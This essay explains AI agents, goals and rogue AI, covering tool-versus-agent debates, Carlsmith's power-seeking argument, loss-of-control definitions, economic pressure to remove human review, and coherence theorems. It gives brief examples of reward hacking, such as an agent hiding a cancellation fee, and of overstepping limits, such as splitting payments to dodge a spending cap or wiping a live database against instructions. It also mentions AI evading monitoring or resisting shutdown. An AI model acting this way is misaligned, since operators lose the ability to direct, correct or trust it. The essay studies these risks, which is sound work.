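# Why AI agents with their own goals may be unavoidable, and what rogue AI would look like

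## What agents, goals and rogue behaviour mean

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards an end, without a person approving each step. Companies already sell agents that write software or operate a web browser. Many researchers expect commercial and technical pressure to produce far more capable ones, and some fear that a few of these will act against the people who run them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, traces this fear to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener.

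People often treat three separate claims as one: that companies will build agents, that some agents will have goals nobody chose, and that this will end in catastrophe. Someone can be sure that agents are coming and still doubt that they will pursue goals of their own, or can accept both claims and expect the damage to be small.

### Tools and agents

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed any very powerful AI would be an agent. His counter-example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and look at another. Karnofsky saw no reason such a program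 would ever try to trick its user.

Karnofsky wrote out the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the data D. A tool then summarises the result for a person, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions score well. An agent executes A. The intelligence is all in the calculation, so a programmer who can separate the two steps can build a system that calculates without acting. Karnofsky thought the steps could be separated in most or all modern software, but he was less confident that this holds for intelligence in general.

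A tool AI is a system that only gives answers or plans, which people decide whether to carry out. The distinction between tools and agents is less clear in practice. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern points out that countless drivers follow Google Maps, and that this changes the traffic.

A language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The same model can serve as a tool or as an agent. Suppose someone wants a long weekend in Lisbon for under £400. Used as a tool, the model replies with an itinerary and the traveller does the booking. To turn the model into an agent, a developer wraps it in ordinary software, which engineers call scaffolding or a harness. The harness lists the tools the model may use, such as a flight search, the traveller's calendar and a payment form.

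The model's first output is now a request to search for Friday flights. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. The model then requests the calendar, which shows a meeting on Friday afternoon, and next requests a search for evening departures. If the airline's site returns a message that the fare is gone, the harness adds that to the text too, and the model requests a different flight. The cycle stops when the model reports a completed booking or the harness reaches a limit on time or spending.

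In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) settles on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", after collecting 211 competing definitions from other people. The text that builds up as the loop runs serves as short-term memory. For long-term memory, a developer can add a tool that saves notes and retrieves them next time, so that the agent avoids early flights for a traveller who once complained about them. The goal doesn't have to come from a person, since in some products one model sets tasks for others. OpenAI defines an agent as a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user", which Willison finds much too vague. This definition leaves out the mechanism, but it does convey that the user doesn't approve each step.

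The same model can write an itinerary or book the flight, depending on what the surrounding software does with its output.

### Goals, judged by behaviour

Willison also says that people can form their own goals and intentions and that AI agents cannot. If a goal means a felt desire, he may well be right. The case for worrying about rogue AI uses a weaker definition, in which a system has a goal if it keeps steering towards an outcome when conditions change. The Lisbon agent meets this definition because it finds another flight when it loses the first, whereas a script that clicks the same buttons in the same order fails as soon as the airline redesigns its page. Using this definition involves no claim about consciousness. Bengio and colleagues attach the same caveat to their list of worrying capabilities, which they define purely by a system's outputs and their effects.

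However, a definition based on steering alone is too broad, because it includes a thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, therefore adds planning. An "agentic planner" makes and executes plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. For Carlsmith, a system counts, whatever its internal machinery, if people can predict what it does by assuming that it picks actions for their expected results. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, meets this definition, but thermostats and forest fires do not.

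Carlsmith's definition classifies some systems differently from Karnofsky's. Under Carlsmith's, a system that can only answer questions may still be a planner if it chooses its answers for their effects, but a model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not a planner unless writing it serves one of the model's own objectives. So removing the "execute" step does not by itself guarantee that a system has no goals. Carlsmith acknowledges that these concepts are muddy, and he considers this one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

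In his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio describes an autonomous entity as one that sets its own goals and tries to achieve them. He allows that these may be subgoals of goals that people supplied. The Lisbon agent has many such subgoals. For example, nobody told it to get past the airline's login page, but it does so because the booking requires it. This is an instrumental goal, which a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. Agents routinely pursue goals that nobody spelled out, and this is usually why people use them.

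Goals also differ in how long they last. A task goal ends when the task is finished. Once the airline confirms the booking, the agent has nothing left to do. Carlsmith notes that a system can genuinely plan whenever someone gives it a task and have no objectives in between. A persistent goal is an outcome that a system keeps working towards across many steps, obstacles or sessions. An agent told to keep a company's travel costs low, with notes that carry over from week to week, has a persistent goal, which in this case the company chose. The difference is a matter of degree, since even a single booking can take many steps.

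### Training and misalignment

Developers shape a modern model's goals through training rather than writing them in line by line. Much of the model's behaviour as an agent comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model tries actions and those that score well become more likely. The score may come from people who rate the results or from an automatic check, such as a test of whether a piece of code works.

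Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a simulated agent whose score depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see, and which learned to put a bucket over its head. Similarly, a booking agent trained on the share of customers who click "confirm" might learn not to mention the cancellation fee.

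A system is misaligned when it pursues ends that its developers or operators did not intend. An operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and is entitled to direct or stop it. Some writers apply the word "misaligned" to a system's goals and others to its behaviour. Carlsmith's definition covers unintended behaviour that arises from problems with the system's objectives. This excludes incompetence, such as an agent booking the wrong Friday because it misread the calendar.

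Thorstad observes that even a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. Proof that agents are misaligned to some degree is therefore weak evidence of danger without evidence of the misalignment's extent and direction. Misalignment also does not imply that the operator has lost control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two because good enough safeguards might contain a misaligned system. They add that it is disputed whether safeguards can be good enough for a highly capable one.

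### Rogue AI and loss of control

A rogue AI is an AI agent that knowingly acts against its operators' wishes in pursuit of some end. "Knowingly" again describes behaviour. The prohibition was part of the information the system was using, and the system worked around it or concealed what it had done. The Lisbon agent would be making an error if it confused euros with pounds and overspent. Suppose instead that it reaches the £400 cap, finds a second card among the traveller's saved details and splits the payment so that neither charge triggers the limit. That looks like rogue behaviour on a tiny scale, though a defender could reply that the agent read the cap as applying to each card. Arguments over real incidents often depend on this sort of question.

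Bengio instead defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. He includes systems that a murderous person builds for that purpose, even though such a system obeys its operator and so is not rogue in the sense of defying the people in charge of it.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared official definitions and found that they diverge. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording arguably covers a coding agent that wiped a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing.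 The same incident does not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because regaining control was simple. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader than either and covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Two officials could therefore agree on the facts of an incident but disagree about whether anyone had lost control.

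Rogue AI is a form of active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine their operators, for instance by evading monitoring or resisting shutdown. People can also lose control passively, without any disobedience from the AI, by handing over decisions until they cannot take them back. Uuk and colleagues attribute passive loss of control to competitive pressure and to trust in the systems' judgement, as the decisions grow too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. A firm might let agents book its travel, then choose its suppliers, then set its budgets, and find after some years that no employee could do any of these tasks.

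Stix and colleagues propose a three-degree scale for severity. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate economic damage. They sorted outcomes by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. The upper boundary is about $1.4 billion of damage, which is the $1 billion that a US government risk assessment of 2011 used to mark a national-level event for cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation.
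- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The scale is useful for sorting cases, but the data behind it are limited. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their 12 scenarios cannot show whether the two vary independently. The cheapest scenario costs $30 billion, so none of them falls in the lowest degree, where every ordinary mishap with an agent today would presumably belong.

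### The argument in six premises

Carlsmith gave the case for catastrophe its most explicit form. He restricts it to systems that plan and that have two further properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also have "strategic awareness", meaning that the models they plan with represent fairly accurately what gaining or losing power would lead to. Thorstad supplies the short labels. By 2070, the argument runs:

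1. **Possibility.** It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. **Incentives.** There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. **Power-seeking.** Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
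5. **Disempowerment.** Some of this power-seeking will grow until more or less all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe.** That loss will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith assigns each premise a probability conditional on the ones before it and multiplies them, which gave him about 5 per cent in 2021 and more than 10 per cent a year later. Critics can therefore identify the premise they reject. Someone who thinks companies will always prefer tools, for example, can reject Incentives without discussing alignment. Thorstad criticises Alignment difficulty and Power-seeking because both rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. The fourth premise requires damage roughly seven hundred times the sum at which Stix and colleagues stop using the term "deviation", and the fifth requires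 that nobody manages to reverse it.

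## The economic pressure to let AI act alone

Carlsmith's second premise is that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy AI systems that plan and act. Gwern's economic argument for this is that customers want results, and settle for advice when they can't buy them. A driver would rather be driven to the destination than get an excellent route from Google Maps. An investor has little use for a tip about a share that will be cheap for a few microseconds, because nobody can read it in time. Gwern therefore expects buyers to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than AIs that only advise.

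His other reason is that people are slow. If a person must approve each action, the AI has to wait while that person reads and decides, and the wait matters more as the AI gets faster.

### The reviewer as the slowest step

Gwern relies here on Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

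In this formula, p is the share of the original time spent on the part the AI takes over, and s is how many times faster the AI does that part.

Suppose a report takes ten hours. An analyst spends nine of them writing it and a manager spends one checking it, so p is 0.9. An AI that writes 100 times faster than the analyst finishes in 5.4 minutes, but the manager still needs an hour. The whole job now takes 65.4 minutes, about 9 times faster than before. A later model that writes 1,000 times faster than the analyst saves less than five minutes more. However fast the AI becomes, the manager's hour keeps the speed-up below 10 times, a limit that disappears if the firm stops checking.

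| Speed of the AI compared with the analyst | Speed-up with the manager's check | Manager's share of the remaining time | Speed-up without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 53% | 11 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 92% | 111 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 99% | 1,111 |

The incentive to let AI act alone therefore grows as AI improves. Dropping the check roughly doubles the speed of the process with the slowest AI in the table, and makes it more than 100 times faster with the fastest. Gwern argues that the gain can become large enough to justify replacing the human with an AI that is worse in many other respects, provided it is much faster or cheaper.

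Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounted for half the delay in each decision, the program could never run more than twice as fast as it does now, which Gwern calls a crippling disadvantage. In August 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern doesn't find this surprising, because a firm of this kind can't involve many people in its trading decisions and stay profitable, so when something fails, people struggle to find the fault before the losses grow.

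The calculation assumes that checking always takes an hour, which is doubtful because better AI can also reduce the human's work. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That raises the ceiling without removing the human, although the experiment covered a single task and counted all of the human's work, not just the checking.

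Checking can also take longer, because agents produce more to check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Many of the proofs had formal versions, which a computer can check line by line. A firm loses much less by dropping the human reviewer when a machine can do the checking, so the pressure to let AI act alone should be strongest in fields such as mathematics and programming.

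Firms have options between approving everything and approving nothing. A manager could read one report in twenty, or only those that recommend spending money. Rules like these save time because the manager reads less. An AI system working under one of them is already an agent, since it takes some steps without approval.

Gwern adds that at some point the human check may stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where each player has the help of a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players were leaving most of the play to the program and picking among its suggestions. From around 2007, Gwern writes, wins increasingly came from the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Chess has an unambiguous winner, so players could see when the human had become a liability, but few firms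 get such a clear signal.

Gwern also doubts that airline pilots still make flying safer on balance, because he attributes so many accidents to human error. Airlines still employ pilots, though, so even if he is right, an industry can keep people in a job long after there is a technical case for removing them.

### Rivalry between firms and armies

A firm without competitors could keep its manager and accept a ninefold speed-up. But if a rival drops the manager's check, it can deliver in minutes what the cautious firm delivers in an hour, and customers who care about speed will switch. Gwern points out that people's preferences differ, so someone will choose to use agents even if most would rather not. How much the cautious firm loses depends on how much speed is worth in its business. In trading, the profit goes to whoever acts first, but a client who needs a report by Friday gains nothing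 from having it an hour sooner.

AI developers compete on the speed of their research, and they now use agents to do some of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to estimate the effect at one company. The Rundown AI reports that, on clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but this was not a controlled experiment. If METR is right, a developer that made its agents wait for approval would fall behind. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that Anthropic felt pressure from rivals.

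Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI published an account in September of how AI was speeding up its research. At the same time, its chief scientist warned that faster progress was creating new dangers, and called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules. This appeal to the whole industry fits the view that a firm gains little by slowing down alone.

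Gwern's military examples date from 2019 or earlier. The US Air Force had trouble hiring and keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that operational pressure was leading these overseers to approve decisions without real scrutiny. The Pentagon had always promised to keep a human in the decision-making loop, but Gwern writes that by 2019 its papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could audit only after the event. The same pressure for speed exists in trading, but in war a slow decision may lose a battle. However, a staff shortage and a change in official language are far from showing that armies have handed over the decision to fire.

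### How much work people hand over

If the economic argument is right, we should expect people to give agents longer tasks and require fewer approvals as the agents become more capable. The growth in capability is easier to document than the loss of approvals. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, which METR estimates mostly by paying skilled people to attempt the tasks. METR then finds the horizon by fitting a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to task length.

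METR estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought this was much too conservative. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

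METR stresses that the time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent acts alone. Agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are also more self-contained than most paid work, with clear criteria that a computer can score. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A 50 per cent success rate is also a poor reason to stop checking an agent's work, unless failures do little damage and are easy to notice.

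In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing a report in MIT Technology Review, says the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

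What people actually delegate is a different matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from November, examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents. The Rundown AI reports these estimates:

- Between March and October, the share of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent. For tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.
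- The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.
- Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase.

The success rates may overstate the agents' ability, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated and may have learned to choose suitable ones. Performance varied a great deal by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) contrasts that success rate with a 75 per cent failure rate on complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. It also reports that the heaviest users ran up bills of $23,000 a day.

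The best evidence of autonomy is the agents' running time, which comes to 45.6 agent-hours a day for each researcher. Someone who did nothing but supervise for eight hours would have about ten and a half minutes for each of those hours, too little to approve every step carefully. More than two thirds of the researchers also had daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. Running time doesn't measure quality, and interviewees complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement, but OpenAI still pays for far more agent work than its staff could watch.

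People still choose the tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, written about an earlier figure of 3.1 agent workdays, describes people deciding what needs doing while several agents take on limited pieces of it. Anthropic instead estimates how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That share, which The Rundown AI also reports, rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, though the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

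Both companies fit the prediction, but neither is a typical employer. They build the agents, their employees know how to use them, and much of their work is writing code that a computer can test. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of how much freedom a bank or a hospital would give an agent.

### Why firms keep people in the loop

A human reviewer is worth paying for if the mistakes they would catch cost more than the review, including the delay. If an online shop's agent gets one refund in 200 wrong, at an average cost of £40, mistakes cost the shop 20p per refund. An employee paid £15 an hour who spends two minutes checking each refund costs 50p, so the shop saves money by skipping the review and accepting the mistakes. But if an agent with the same error rate pays suppliers £50,000 at a time, and wrong payments can't be recovered, mistakes cost an average of £250 per payment, so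 a 50p check is well worth paying for.

Autonomy is therefore likely to spread first through small, reversible tasks, while people keep the steps where a mistake would do the most harm. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken software pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

AI models still make enough errors to give firms a strong reason to keep reviewers for now. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. But these errors are a weaker reason to expect firms to keep reviewers permanently, since a reviewer becomes harder to justify as the error rate falls.

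The shop counted only its own losses. If an agent's mistakes mainly harm customers or strangers, the firm may stop checking its work while the check is still worthwhile for everyone else. Liability laws that make the firm pay for the damage give it a reason to keep the reviewer.

Security is another reason for caution, because a trick that works on one copy of an agent may work on every copy, whereas a fraudster has to fool human clerks one at a time. Gwern mentions the hacking of a drone fleet. He says such failures, along with regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters, may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the economic pressure to adopt them remains.

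A broader objection is that organisations change slowly, whatever the technology can do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard advanced AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the pace of technical progress will. In medicine, they say, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

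Amdahl's law applies here too, but AI can speed up a much smaller share of the process. If discovery took four years of a ten-year programme and trials took six, even instant discovery would make the programme only 1.7 times faster. Removing a manager's approval step would barely help. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent, though, and want researchers to ask whether drug testing itself could become faster.

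Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argued that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, and cited a sepsis-prediction tool that failed when hospitals used it. In the newer essay, they and Bommasani mention the resistance to self-driving cars, which persists even though, they say, the cars are safer than human drivers.

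These examples are evidence against a rapid spread of autonomous agents across the whole economy. They are weaker evidence about software companies, where an agent can write, test and run code without waiting for a regulator or a patient. They also bear more on the pace of change than on its direction, and Gwern's argument doesn't predict the pace. The evidence against him would be stronger if, in an industry with cheap, reliable agents, firms that insisted on approving every step kept winning customers from firms that didn't.

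This economic pressure doesn't favour agents whose goals conflict with their operators'. The shop wants a refund agent that works without supervision but still follows its policy, and it would replace an agent that visibly pursued anything else. The economic argument therefore supports Carlsmith's Incentives premise but leaves Alignment difficulty open. The pressure can also delay the discovery of a conflict, because the reviewer a firm removes to save time is often the person best placed to notice an agent doing something nobody asked for.

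## Why training for hard tasks tends to produce agents

The economic argument works even if an AI that gives advice is as clever as one that acts. Gwern argues that the agent will also be cleverer, because learning to act improves a system's answers. If he is right, a developer who cares only about good answers will still end up building agents. Other researchers reach similar conclusions from the demands of long tasks or from the mathematics of rational choice.

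### An agent can always just answer

An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can give its answer and take no other action. Gwern therefore treats tools as a special case of agents. Let T be the set of strategies open to a tool, A the larger set open to an agent, and V(s) a measure of how well a strategy s performs. Because A contains everything in T,

best V(s) in A ≥ best V(s) in T

Suppose a patient's file fits two illnesses equally well. A tool that sees only the file will name the right illness half the time, however clever it is. An agent that can order a blood test that is 90 per cent accurate will be right 90 per cent of the time. If the file already settles the question, the two systems do equally well.

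The inequality compares the best possible strategies, and training may not find them. Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time to benefit from its early experiments. An agent that has seen too few patients might order the test for everyone. He concedes that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train. He also grants that someone could accept the proof and still think agents and tools are equally intelligent, because "at least as good" includes a tie.

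A doctor could also order the blood test on the tool's recommendation. The test result improves the diagnosis no matter who orders the test. So the argument supports autonomous machines only where sending each action through a person is too slow or expensive. That is often true in training, where a system may need millions of attempts.

### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's more substantial claim is that a system learns faster if it picks its own data, an approach called active learning. For example, an engineer might want to find the load at which a type of cable snaps, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each test shows only whether the cable held at one load, and the snapping point is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale.

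If the engineer tests ten random loads, the cut-off must lie between the highest load that held and the lowest that snapped. The ten loads and the cut-off make eleven random points, which divide the line into twelve gaps with an average length of 1/12. The cut-off has one gap on each side, so on average a sixth of the line remains in doubt. If the engineer instead tests 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and keeps halving, ten tests leave 1/1,024 of the line in doubt. Random testing would need 2,046 tests to do as well on average. In general, the number of tests needed to narrow the doubt to a fraction ε of the line is proportional to 1/ε when loads are random, but only to log(1/ε) when each load is chosen using the earlier results. Gwern takes this result from a survey by the computer scientist Burr Settles.

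Most of the gain comes from using each result to choose the next test. Ten evenly spaced loads, planned in advance, would still leave 1/11 of the line. The example favours the method because it has a single unknown and no false results. For more ordinary experiments, Gwern cites gains of 50 per cent or more over naive designs.

A system can choose questions while having a goal only in the loosest sense. The halving procedure, which fits into a few lines of code, homes in on the cut-off wherever that lies, but it has a goal only in the way a thermostat does. It has no model of anything beyond the line and stops after the tenth test. Much of what Gwern counts as action is similar, including attention mechanisms, with which a network concentrates its computation on the most relevant parts of an input, and programs that tune another network's settings. A system can make thousands of such choices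 and still be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because they are all part of the calculation and a person decides what to do with the result.

The argument is more persuasive for tasks where useful data don't exist until someone acts. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that only studied the collection could never learn to grip. It has to try its best movement, see what goes wrong and try again. Gwern also points out that AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that no human game had contained. But the goal AlphaGo acquired was to win at Go, so learning by acting can produce a very capable planner that plans only within a game.

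### Long tasks and obstacles

Some people noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), argues that this is more or less the same fact as their being bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects. He uses "wanting" to describe behaviour that steers towards an outcome despite obstacles. Long projects always run into surprises, so a system can finish them only if it keeps returning to its target instead of pursuing a new one after each surprise.

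Suppose every step of a task has the same small chance of a mistake that ruins the whole attempt.

| Chance of a ruinous mistake per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its steps, but notices and fixes nine in ten mistakes, moves from the middle row to the bottom one. Its chance of completing a 1,000-step task rises from about 1 in 23,000 to more than 1 in 3. Training that rewards finishing long tasks therefore strongly rewards noticing and fixing mistakes, even if nobody set out to build a persistent system.

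Soares calls his point almost tautological, which limits what it can prove. If wanting means reaching an outcome despite obstacles, then any system that completes long tasks wants something by definition, but we can't infer from this what it will do afterwards. The Lisbon agent's goal, for instance, ends with the booking. Soares argues separately, and by his own account more briefly, that a system's goal may differ from the one its developers trained for.

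The steering can also happen outside the AI. A building firm can finish a bridge despite strikes and storms, even though few of its bricklayers think much about the bridge. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggests that a person could decide each morning what an AI should do, while the AI plans no further than the end of the day. Together they could pursue a goal for years without the AI having a long-term goal of its own. Shah doesn't claim this would be safe, since a very capable system might do a lot of damage in a day.

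In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong describes how a tool could become an agent even if it isn't used for long tasks. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the money, energy and influence available. The tool is itself an available resource, perhaps the most capable one, so for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it. The plan might do this less explicitly, by having people consult the tool constantly and follow its advice, which has much the same effect.

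One commenter objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips "and stop" wouldn't create an agent that keeps making them, because that would break the instruction. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" ends the tool's work but doesn't restrict what the plan contains. The user could add restrictions, but would need to know which plans to exclude.

The idea now sounds less strange. If a firm asks a language model for the cheapest way to process 10,000 invoices, the model may well give the sensible answer that a language model should process them. It can reach that answer by ranking the options reasonably, without any hidden desire to act. But a person still has to accept the plan, so Armstrong's argument mostly adds to the economic pressure and doesn't show that training a tool turns it into an agent.

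### Circular preferences and their cost

A more abstract argument begins with how inconsistent preferences can lose an agent money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of Soares's institute, did much to popularise it. Suppose the Lisbon agent prefers a hotel in Alfama to one in Baixa, Baixa to Chiado, and Chiado to Alfama, and will pay £1 to swap a booking for one it prefers. It starts with Alfama. A travel site offers it Chiado, then Baixa, then Alfama, each for £1. The agent accepts every offer and ends up with its original booking, £3 poorer. After 100 rounds it has lost £300. Philosophers call this a money pump.

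A capable agent, the argument continues, would notice such losses and stop. Once it had removed every inconsistency of this kind, it would behave like a maximiser of expected utility. That means it would act as though it gave each outcome a number, its utility, and chose the option with the highest average, weighting each number by its probability:

expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices fit this description if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. Transitivity rules out circles like the one above. Completeness requires that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. The other two, independence and continuity, concern gambles. Many writers on AI risk inferred from this theorem that highly capable systems will pursue goals and seek the resources to achieve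 them.

Shah's reply is that any behaviour at all can count as maximising something. For any system, he defines a utility function that awards a point whenever the system does what it was going to do anyway:

U(h, a) = 1 if the system takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The system then gets the highest possible score at every step. A robot that only twitches maximises its own function perfectly. Even the hotel agent can count as consistent if its preferences cover whole histories, because it may prefer a history with a lot of swapping. So we can't tell whether a system pursues a goal in the ordinary sense from the fact that it maximises some utility function. Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems anyway, but because of what they want and how they train AI, not because of the theorem.

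Grace (2021) defends a more modest conclusion against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She argues that coherence arguments still imply a force toward goal-directed behaviour, which she takes to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Such a force could exist without guaranteeing that a system becomes goal-directed.

*There are no coherence theorems* challenges the mathematics on different grounds. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem states which preferences fit the formula, but it doesn't mention exploitation. Showing that an agent with other preferences will lose money requires further assumptions, and the essay rejects one that supports completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. This person has a gap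 in their preferences, because if they were exactly indifferent, they would prefer the egg with the dollar.

A dealer could exploit such a gap by getting the person to swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone. The person can prevent this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. The essay shows that if an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices, following this rule never requires it to act against its preferences. The agent can therefore avoid the loss without being an expected-utility maximiser.

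This refutes the claim that every capable agent must maximise a single quantity. It is much weaker evidence that capable agents will lack goals, since an agent that values both the egg and the album, and remembers what it has refused, is already pursuing goals quite competently.

Supporters of the coherence argument can also reply that training supplies what the theorem lacks. Developers usually score systems on results, such as games won or software tests passed. A system that goes round in circles scores badly, so training tends to remove the habit. I think this reply succeeds, but the argument then barely needs the theorem, because the pressure towards goals comes from scoring systems on results.

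### How far ahead planning pays

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman grant for the sake of argument that someone could build an AI with long-term goals, but they doubt that it would have much advantage over people who use AIs with short-term goals. Their "short-term" category includes driving a car, trading shares and writing software to a specification, so it covers many agents. Long-term goals involve strategies that unfold over years and among many people, and that nobody can judge with confidence until the end.

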